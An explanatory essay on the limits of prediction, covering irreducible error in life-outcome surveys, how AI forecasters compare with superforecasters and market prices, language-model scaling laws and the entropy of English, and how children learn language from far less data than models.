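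Other causes were present before age 9, but the surveys missed them or recorded them crudely. An elderly neighbor got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and no survey question covered this. When asked how close she was to her mother, Hennessey chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house, but the model couldn't distinguish her from children whose mothers were merely distant.

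These stories show how a detailed record can fail to determine an outcome, but they don't measure how much each cause contributed to the error. The families were also explaining grades they already knew, and people can usually find a plausible explanation in hindsight. The interviews didn't reveal any small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

Learning error was probably large too, because 2,121 families are very few for so many variables. Suppose an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact. The model would still have 500,500 quantities to estimate, or about 236 for each training family. A request for "more data" is therefore ambiguous, since more families and more questions have different effects:

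| Change to the data | Irreducible error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| More families, same questions | Unchanged | Falls |
| More questions, same families | Falls, if the answers are relevant | May rise |
| More of both | Falls, if the answers are relevant | May rise or fall |

Chance may account for some of the remaining error, but the survey data give no way to tell chance from an unrecorded cause. Nobody could have predicted the death of Bella's father from the survey. A medical record might or might not have given some warning.

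### Locating the ceiling

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, reply that nobody can know whether all the reducible error is gone, so nobody can say how predictable lives are in general. Both groups accept that error is irreducible only for a given input and differ mainly in what they expect. Lundberg and colleagues think predictions from long-running surveys will usually still have low accuracy, while Yan and Rahal think life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict.

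As evidence, Yan and Rahal point to studies that make predictions from government records or children's essays, often using generative AI. They say these studies are beginning to reach high accuracy. One trained a model on Danish registers of the jobs, incomes and health care of millions of people. Among other things, the model predicted who would die within four years. Registers cover more people and record more facts about each person, so they can reduce both kinds of error. But success at predicting deaths over four years doesn't show that it's possible to predict grades six years ahead. Lundberg and colleagues also warn that the facts in such records may be less useful for prediction than answers to survey questions.

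Poor predictions can make an outcome seem less predictable than it is. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026) reports an R² of 0.013 for the best machine-learning predictions of how long individuals live. Most of the predicted ages at death were between 76 and 82. The models used basic social and demographic facts, so the result doesn't imply that the other 99% of the variation in lifespan is due to chance. A doctor who has just diagnosed an advanced cancer can predict that patient's lifespan much better.

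The ceiling must be at least as high as the best score so far. The Challenge therefore suggests that the survey answers allow an R² of at least about 0.19 for grades. It doesn't show how much higher the ceiling is, but later events like the death of Bella's father must keep the ceiling below 1.

### A prediction about AI forecasters

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the idea of irreducible error to world events. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the prediction. Alexander usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but had not found a decisive argument against this claim.

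They argue that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible and that human performance is already close to the limit. As Sotala pointed out about prediction in general, the first claim doesn't imply the second.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions are about regularly published data, such as economic statistics and stock prices. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

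In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Each p-value is roughly the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it.

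The main weakness is that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, while the AI systems answered later questions. The comparison therefore relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the institute acknowledges becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is relevant to a prediction about teams. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published any results by early December.

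Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares people and bots on the same questions. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. The score for each question is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

so a negative average means that the professionals did better. Dividing by 100 and multiplying by 1.44 converts the score into bits of loss. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the professionals finished that season ahead by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935.

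| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Bots' extra loss per question (bits) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 0.13 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.018 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.004 | No |

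This is a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim than ForecastBench, because the human forecasts are recent and come from a team. Metaculus says that in spring the professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. But the spring contest had only 99 shared questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to +2.37, so the bots could have been slightly better or noticeably worse. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

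### Why parity doesn't show a ceiling

We would expect people and AI systems to get equal scores if both had reached the ceiling. We would also expect this for a while if AI systems were still improving and were passing the human level. Alexander thinks the next year of results should give a good idea of which is happening, and that two years should settle it.

AI systems may also match people's accuracy because they rely on what people think. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system did as well as the market at predicting US interest-rate decisions. The system's explanations for some of its forecasts cited market-based trackers. A system that mostly repeats a human consensus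 will score about as well as that consensus, even if more accurate forecasts are possible.

Current forecasters, both human and artificial, also seem to predict less accurately than they could. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents can't read some web pages that people can, and are sometimes overconfident. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents, which makes these admissions of weakness more credible. Better access to documents would give the agents more information, and less overconfidence would improve their use of the information they already have.

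Errors that repeatedly go in one direction are another sign of room for improvement. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September. One surprise proves little, but forecasters can correct for a consistent bias once they notice it. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that crowd forecasts on about a million questions from four platforms generally matched how often events happened, but were also systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

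A forecaster can be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and still not predict as well as possible. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring Metaculus contest resolved as "no". A forecaster who gave each one a 33% chance of "yes" would have been well calibrated without knowing anything about the events.

### The market price as a baseline

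A forecaster who sees a market price can repeat it as their own forecast. An ideal predictor who sees the price would do at least as well as the price on average, so a forecaster who does worse has failed to use the available information. The price's accuracy is therefore another lower bound on the best accuracy that information allows.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (August 2026) tested 527 ForecastBench entries against market prices. Each entry had answered at least 50 market questions with known outcomes. The test found that 442 entries did significantly worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it after correcting for the 527 tests. Without the correction, only the Cassi system and the median superforecaster were significantly better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that the uncorrected test is fair for these two because other people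 had singled them out weeks earlier.

Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price the forecasters saw, but the benchmark's scores use the price from the day the forecasts were due, about ten days later. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the earlier one, so an entry that copied the earlier price could count as worse than the market. In a simpler comparison with the price forecasters saw, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, about three-quarters, did no better than a copier, so most entries were still below the ceiling.

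Dominus also compares how ForecastBench's own models performed with and without the price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, their typical score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models' own judgment made their forecasts slightly worse. The comparison shows how much information the price contains, but it doesn't show how well AI can forecast, because these models lacked the research tools that the best entries use.

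Market prices aren't the limit of forecasting accuracy either. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* compares Good Judgment's superforecasters with the prediction market Polymarket on the day before the election. Across 16 races, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 and the market 0.101 (lower is better), assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. Good Judgment was grading its own forecasts, and the races were not independent. Its superforecasters had been more confident than the market about Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and all three won, so one national swing may explain much of the advantage.

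### Trading profits

Alexander's July post reports much more impressive results. The founder of one AI forecasting company said that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but these are the founders' own accounts, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to report their results.

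Even if the claims are true, such profits don't require forecasts much better than the market's. Turning $35 into $2 million takes about 16 doublings. In a series of even-odds bets, the fastest a bettor's money can grow, in doublings per bet, equals the number of bits of uncertainty that the bettor's information removes. A bettor who is right 54% of the time has an advantage of 0.0046 bits per bet, so about 3,400 bets would be enough. That is about 110 a week for seven months, and Alexander says that AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets every week. The calculation ignores fees and assumes that each bet settles before the next, so a real trader would need a somewhat larger advantage.

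A trader can also choose which markets to enter, while ForecastBench averages over all of its questions. A system could be worse than the market on most questions and still make money by betting only on the few where it has good reason to think the price is wrong. So the profits would be compatible with Dominus's results. They would show that some prices didn't reflect all the available information, but not how much more accurate the average forecast could become. The founder who made $2 million didn't expect to do it again, because the system had already taken the easy money and similar systems were now competing for the rest.

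### What would reveal a ceiling

To find the limit of forecasting accuracy, researchers would need to vary the forecasters and their information separately. Yan and Rahal call for experiments of this kind on life outcomes. For world events, researchers could first give increasingly capable models the same questions and documents. If the scores stopped improving, the models might have reached the best accuracy those documents allow. Researchers could then add information, such as local-language news, market prices or unpublished data. If the scores improved again, that would show that the documents had limited accuracy, rather than the events themselves. If neither stronger models nor more information helped, and the scores had stopped close to the human level, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human forecasters are near the limit would be much more convincing.

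The researchers would have to report the results separately for each time horizon. Yan and Rahal note that predicting how a person will vote is easier for the next election than for the third election from now. Forecasts a week ahead might stop improving while forecasts a year ahead kept improving, and averaging them would hide the difference.

The mix of questions can also produce a false plateau. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to improve on it. Scores on these questions could level off while models were still improving on the uncertain ones. Short runs of results can mislead as well. Between late 2024 and mid-2025 the Metaculus bots fell further behind the professionals, but by spring 2026 they had almost caught up.

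Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is studying AI forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build rival civilizations. A researcher can load the same saved game many times and see how often each outcome follows, which would give a good estimate of the best possible forecast from that position. The researcher could then measure how far each forecaster falls short of that, as vision scientists do with an ideal observer. World politics is much harder to forecast than a game, so the gap there might be a different size.

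## Why prediction error falls more slowly as data grows

The spring 2026 Metaculus contest compared people and bots on 99 questions, far too few to measure how accuracy depends on the amount of data behind a forecast. But a language model makes a scored prediction at every token, so researchers can train many models on different amounts of text, compare their losses and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results.

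Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, produced the best-known one. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss per token (in natural-logarithm units), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, with estimated values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

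E is the loss an ideal predictor of the same text would still have. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even after perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

Two models from Google DeepMind show how the terms trade off. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, about as many as most large models of its time. By the formula, its limited size added 0.05 to its loss and its limited data 0.25. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a smaller model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is larger, at 0.08, but its data term is only 0.16, so its predicted loss is 1.94, compared with 1.99 for Gopher. In practice, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

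### What each improvement costs

Doubling the data multiplies the last term by 2^(−0.28), or 0.82, so it removes about 18% of the excess loss from limited data. Halving that excess takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times as much data. Each doubling removes the same 18%, but of a smaller remainder, and requires twice as many new tokens as the last. After a doubling, one more token lowers the loss by only 41% as much as before. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, doubling the data would lower the total loss by about 1.5%.

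The constants are somewhat uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart and refitted the same formula. They found a higher floor and a higher data exponent.

| | 2022 fit | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Cut in the data-related excess from doubling the data | 18% | 22% |
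| Data needed to halve that excess | 12 times as much | 6.7 times as much |
| Data needed to cut it to a tenth | 3,700 times as much | 540 times as much |
| Data-related excess at 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The first fit had two problems. The fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, which made it stop too early, as the 2022 team has confirmed. The paper also rounded the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The new constants are also more consistent with how Chinchilla was trained. The old ones imply that a model of its size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, in line with their two other methods and the re-estimate.

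In both versions, returns to data diminish much more strongly than they do for the bent coin. The coin's excess loss depends on the square of the error in the estimated bias, so doubling the number of flips halves the excess loss. Text must have some property that makes it harder to learn completely.

### How much of the past helps to predict the future

Bialek and colleagues worked out how learning slows when there is more to learn than the bias of a coin. They write the entropy of a record of N symbols as

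S(N) = S₀N + S₁(N)

where S₀ is the fresh uncertainty that each symbol brings however long the record is, and S₁ is everything else. The information that N past symbols provide about the next M is S(N) + S(M) − S(N + M). The S₀ terms cancel, since S₀N + S₀M equals S₀(N + M). Only S₁ can help with prediction, and it always grows more slowly than the record. This is why the useful share of the data shrinks toward zero, which they call "a law of diminishing returns".

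They call the useful part predictive information. The amount by which one more symbol increases it equals the excess loss that an ideal learner still has at that point. So the way predictive information grows determines the shape of the learning curve, and there are three possibilities:

| Growth of predictive information | Example | Effect of doubling the data on an ideal learner's excess loss |
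|---|---|---|
| Stops at a fixed amount | A signal that repeats exactly | Hardly any excess is left to remove |
| In proportion to log N | A bent coin, or any rule with a fixed number of unknown parameters | Halves it |
| As a power of N | A source with ever more, ever fainter regularities | Cuts it by less than half |

Bialek and colleagues illustrated the last case with a simulated chain of a billion magnets. Each magnet influenced all the others, though distant ones only weakly. Longer stretches of the chain revealed fainter influences from farther away, so there was always more to learn.

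Language seems to resemble that chain. If the data term in the scaling law measured only what an ideal learner still lacked, predictive information would grow roughly as D^0.72 under the 2022 fit and D^0.63 under the re-estimate. Twice as much text would then contain about 65% and 55% more predictive information, respectively. These figures are rough because real models also make mistakes that an ideal learner would avoid.

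### Predicting the exponent from the text itself

This classification doesn't explain why the exponent for text should be near 0.3 and not, say, 0.1 or 0.8. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate an exponent from two properties of a body of text. Their idea is that more data lets a model make use of words further back. The argument runs as follows, for a model trained on P tokens:

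1. The correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, as n^(−δ).
2. Chance coincidences blur any correlation measured from P tokens, by an amount proportional to 1/√P.
3. A model can learn to use tokens at distance n only if their correlation stands out from this noise. The usable distance therefore grows as P^(1/2δ).
4. The uncertainty about the next token falls toward a limit as the known context gets longer, and the part above the limit shrinks as n^(−γ).
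5. Putting the usable distance into step 4 gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/2δ).

The predicted data exponent is therefore γ/(2δ). (Cagnetta and colleagues write β for δ, but this β isn't the one in the Chinchilla formula.) Returns diminish because detecting a correlation half as strong takes four times as much text, and correlations weaken with distance (steps 2 and 3).

They measured both properties on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They found δ by counting how often pairs of tokens occur together. Counting doesn't work for γ because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so they used the losses of trained models at each context length. Models of several different designs gave nearly the same curve, which suggests that γ is a property of the text rather than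 the model.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (how fast uncertainty falls with context) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| δ (how fast correlations fade with distance) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/2δ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Data needed to double the usable distance | 3.4 times as much | 3.7 times as much |
| Cut in the excess loss from doubling that distance | 20% | 17% |
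| Data needed to halve the excess loss | about 42 times as much | about 140 times as much |

They then trained models from scratch on different-sized subsets of each collection. The losses fell at about the predicted rates on both, although they had not adjusted the prediction to fit the losses. In a more demanding test, they checked whether the learning curves for different context lengths were all the same curve, stretched by amounts that depend only on γ and δ, as the theory implies. After rescaling, the curves lay almost on top of each other, and for TinyStories the match got visibly worse when the researchers moved δ outside its margin of error.

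The theory assumes that once a model can detect correlations at some distance, it soon learns to use them well. Cagnetta and colleagues found that this held on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens. But in all their experiments the usable distance was only a few tens of tokens, about the length of a few sentences. Today's leading models train on trillions of tokens and can handle contexts of 100,000 or more, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism dominates at that scale. In WikiText, the rate at which correlations decay already changes beyond about 32 tokens.

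The predicted exponents are also well below those in the Chinchilla formula, but the two sets can't be compared directly because the texts differ and so does the treatment of the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues subtract the floor, E, before measuring how fast the rest of the loss shrinks, while Cagnetta and colleagues compare their prediction with the whole loss. A curve that falls toward a lower floor needs a smaller exponent to fit the same results.

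A rival explanation attributes the slowdown to rare patterns rather than distant ones. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) treats text as a huge collection of separate patterns whose frequencies follow a power law, so a few are common and most are rare. More data lets a model learn rarer patterns. A simplified version shows how this can produce a scaling law. Suppose the k-th most common pattern occurs with frequency proportional to 1/k^1.4. After D tokens, a learner has met patterns up to a rank of about D^0.71, and those it has missed make up a share of the text proportional to D^(−0.29). The exponent here is close to the 2022 one, but only because 1.4 is a convenient choice.

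 Here I stands for the power of k in the toy version, and I = 2 would give an exponent of 0.5.

Both explanations may be partly right but incomplete. Cagnetta and colleagues mention work in which models trained on random walks, which have no obvious power-law structure, still improved according to a power law. They also suggest that their own exponent may reflect a fundamental limit set by the text, but they note that convolutional networks (an older design often used for images) learned artificial data with a nested, grammar-like structure from fewer examples than the theory allows for. The exponent may therefore describe how today's models learn from text, and error might fall faster with more data for a different kind of learner.

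### How unpredictable is English?

The remaining term, E, matters most to the dispute about limits because it seems to limit how accurate predictions can get. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it that way, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls it a theoretical lower bound on loss that no model can reach. On this reading, a model whose loss equaled E would have nothing left to learn from text.

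In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon tried to measure the entropy of English by having a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, learning the right letter after each mistake. In one passage the person got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right, and most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another version the person kept guessing until the letter was right. Out of 102 symbols, 79 took one guess and eight took more than five.

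The numbers of guesses contain all the information in the passage, because an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order could use the numbers to reconstruct the text. Most of the numbers are 1, so their entropy is low. Shannon could calculate upper and lower bounds on the entropy of the text from how often each number came up.

The guesses improved with context, from 18% right on the first try with no preceding letters to 51% with four and 80% with 100. Shannon concluded that a letter carries about 1 bit when the reader knows the previous 100, less than half of the 2.3 bits he had estimated from patterns of up to eight letters. He thought the figure might fall further with whole paragraphs or chapters, but would then depend more on the type of text. Mahoney gives Shannon's bounds as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, and argues from tests on a simple computer model of English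 that the true value is below 1.

Shannon thought the uncertainty had almost leveled off by 100 letters. In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg pointed out that Shannon's data also fit a curve that falls toward zero in proportion to one over the square root of the context length. People can't easily play the guessing game with thousands of letters of context, so the question stayed open.

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) had four language models predict text with contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. On a large collection of web pages, the models' loss fell as the context grew and showed no sign of leveling off by the end of that range. Three of the four models, built by different groups, agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. With more context, the models also became almost certain of a growing share of the tokens.

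A model's loss can only overstate the uncertainty in the text, so these results put an upper limit on that uncertainty. Scheibner and colleagues also counted pairs of characters directly, without using a model, and found faint correlations between characters thousands of positions apart. When they trained a model of their own, it learned to use short contexts quickly and long ones slowly, as the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues would lead us to expect.

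Poetry was harder to predict, and its curve did seem to level off. Scheibner and colleagues can't tell whether this is due to poetry itself or to how much of it the models had trained on.

If the decline on web text continued forever, the entropy per character would approach zero, meaning that the total amount of new information in a text would grow more slowly than its length. Actual readers would still be uncertain about what comes next, because their context is limited. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, calls it an open question whether the true limit is above zero, and finds that over the lengths available in novels, the part of the entropy that grows steadily with length can't be reliably separated from the part that grows more slowly.

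The entropy of text as a whole seems unlikely to be exactly zero. Newspapers print lottery numbers, which nobody can predict from earlier text. If one character in 10,000 were a random digit, the entropy would be at least 0.0003 bits per character. That is thousands of times less than Shannon's estimate, so this argument doesn't rule out a limit far below anything that models have reached.

### Why the fitted E may not be the true floor

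Nobody has observed a model reach its error floor, E. Researchers estimate E by extending a curve beyond their results, and the estimate depends on which curve they choose. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to results from models trained on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gives a substantial floor, while the Farseer formula gives one close to zero.

Even with a single formula, a lower floor and a smaller exponent can produce almost the same curve. Take a model so large that its size no longer matters, and compare two sets of constants that agree at 10 billion and at 1 trillion tokens:

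| Training tokens | Loss with E = 1.69 and β = 0.28 | Loss with E = 1.60 and β = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 100 billion | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| 1 trillion | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.60 |

The two curves differ by at most about 0.015 over a hundredfold range of data, and Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses from the chart only to within about 0.01. But halving the excess loss takes 23 times as much data on the second curve, compared with 12 times on the first.

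*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) notes that two model designs that predict the same data must have the same true floor, but fitting them separately can give different estimates of it, because E absorbs other differences between the designs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes its own data well, but predicts the losses of larger training runs less accurately the further they lie beyond the runs used to fit it.

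The losses that models have reached provide firmer evidence, but they only set an upper limit on the floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working floor of 0.593 bits per byte for contexts of 512 bytes, extrapolated from the results of published models. The best of the reference models, Kimi-K2-Base, has reached 0.638. The true floor for that text and context length can't be higher than 0.638, but it could be well below 0.593.

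### A floor for one input

Even a perfectly measured E would apply only to a particular kind of text, processed in a particular way. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on computer code, 0.48 on legal documents, 1.03 on chat logs and 1.11 on mathematics problems. Part of that variation comes from the model's mistakes, but the true floors surely differ too, and a single E averages over whatever mixture of text the researchers chose. E also depends on the length of the context, as the results of Scheibner and colleagues show, and on how the data are divided into tokens. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, and warns that its losses can't be compared directly with those for language.

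*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor on prediction error into a part that richer context could remove and a part that would remain, and points out that larger models and more training data change neither. For example, if the earlier lines of a medical record fit two diseases equally well, more training won't help a model predict which one the doctor diagnosed, but adding a scan to the record might.

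We also can't infer much from the floor about how capable a predictor would have to be to reach it. Suppose a web page shows the Zodiac Killer's 340-symbol cipher followed by its solution. An ideal predictor that had never seen the solution would assign it a high probability, so the solution's letters would add very little to E. To match it, a model would have to break the cipher as it read the page, and people took 51 years to break it. A model could therefore be far better than any person at such tasks and still have a loss above E.

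## Learning more from the same data

If a model's loss is still above the floor, its developers can train it on more text or find ways for it to learn more from the text they have. A learner's sample efficiency is how much it learns from a given amount of data. Children seem to be far more sample-efficient than language models, because they learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words the models are trained on.

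### Words heard and words read

Many large models train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion words, according to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), which is 20,000 to 200,000 times as many as a child hears by age five. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the child's total at about 50 million words by that age, when children already process grammar much as adults do. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) estimates at most 30 to 40 million words by age three, and *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates 100 million to 1 billion by age 13.

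But a large model also learns dozens of languages, case law and organic chemistry. Much of this consists of separate facts that have to be learned one by one. A fairer comparison would train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and test it on something children also learn, such as grammar.

### What 100 million words can teach

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, makes this comparison. The call for its fourth round, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), keeps the two standard limits of 10 million and 100 million words. The contest's best-known test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair breaks a rule of grammar, and a model is right if it gives the other sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

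The best model that Bazin and colleagues compared scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. Ten times as much text removed only about a quarter of the model's errors, and most of the learning happened within the first 10 million words. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens.

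Small amounts of text teach other things much less well. Models trained on 10 million or 50 million words were hardly better than chance at forming questions. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that even with 100 million words, models leveled off at about 75% on binding, the rules for what words like "himself" can refer to, while children reach 90% by age six. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reported that the best entry so far under the 100-million-word limit had scored only 59.5% on a test of basic world knowledge where guessing scores 50%. In *Baby Scale* (2026), models trained on the speech around individual children kept improving at grammar with more words, but improved much less at meaning and world knowledge.

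A modest library contains plenty of examples of common grammatical patterns because they appear on every page, but most facts appear rarely. A large share of the trillions of words used to train leading models therefore probably goes toward facts and rare patterns, and poor learning may explain less of the gap between children and machines than the word counts suggest.

Researchers disagree about how much the contest shows about children. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who organize it, conclude that models can learn robust rules of language from a human amount of text, though not yet in a humanlike way. Bazin and colleagues reply that the models still fall short of people, and that the comparison favors the models. Most models read their text 3 to 10 times, so one with a 100-million-word limit may process a billion words, while a child hears each sentence once.

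### Why children need fewer words

One explanation is that children have more information than the word count measures. They see and touch the things people talk about, and *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) discusses the suggestion that internet text is less varied than a child's experience. If this is right, machines may need other kinds of data rather than a better way of learning. BabyLM's results offer little support so far. No entry in its 2024 image-and-text track beat the organizers' own models, and the only entry in 2025 did worse than them. But the organizers supplied preprocessed images, which may have held the entrants back. Children born blind also learn to talk, so sight alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

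Children also choose what to attend to, asking questions and ignoring speech that is far too hard for them. A machine might likewise learn more from the same text by choosing well what to practice on. Arranging text from easy to hard has not consistently helped BabyLM models, but adapting the training to the model's mistakes has worked better. A winning entry in 2025 hid the words the model predicted least accurately, so it practiced mostly on those.

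A third possibility is that children inherit some of the information they need. Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that the speech a child hears fits infinitely many grammars, so children must be born with constraints that rule most of them out. This is a problem of identifiability, and on Chomsky's account evolution supplies the missing information. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, while 10 trillion words take up tens of terabytes. So evolution can't have passed on anything like a language model's training data, though it could have passed on a compact set of expectations about language. Developers could try to give models similar expectations. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes a BabyLM entry that trained first on data chosen for their structure, and then on English, Dutch and Chinese.

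Children may also have better learning rules. Frank analyzed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say at different ages. In the model that fitted best, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

(age)^κ

If every word heard counted equally, κ would be 1, and a 10% increase in age would raise the odds by 10%. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so a 10% increase in age roughly triples the odds. Language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had a κ of about 1.

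For a few years, a child seems to learn more from each further word than from the one before, contrary to the claim that data always give diminishing returns. Frank suggests this is because children's brains mature and because children learn how to learn, using words they know to work out new ones. Some of the acceleration may come from improving speech, since parents' reports also reflect how well a child can speak. If learning rules explain much of the gap, better algorithms could narrow it without new data.

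### How much text is left

Developers have had little reason to economize on text while they could easily get more. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure includes only text good enough for training and allows for training on it several times. They give an 80% chance that training will use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

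In 2022, the same research group, Epoch AI, had estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that it would run out by 2024. Later work found that carefully filtered web pages can be better for training than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can train on the same text more than once without much harm raised it by another factor of two to five.

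The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still estimates that there are about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text and says that training sets are approaching that size. The estimates of 10 trillion and 300 trillion tokens differ largely in what they count. If training sets doubled every year, they would grow from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in about five years, which fits the later part of the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues.

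New writing will not add much in that time. The amount of web text grows by about 3% a year, and AI now writes some of the new text. Jassem (2026), in *Creeping AI*, reported that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation.

### Spending more computing power on fixed data

More computing power doesn't automatically help a model learn more from the same text. In the 2025 BabyLM contest, which limited models to about ten passes over their data, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between the computing power an entry used and its score in the text-only tracks.

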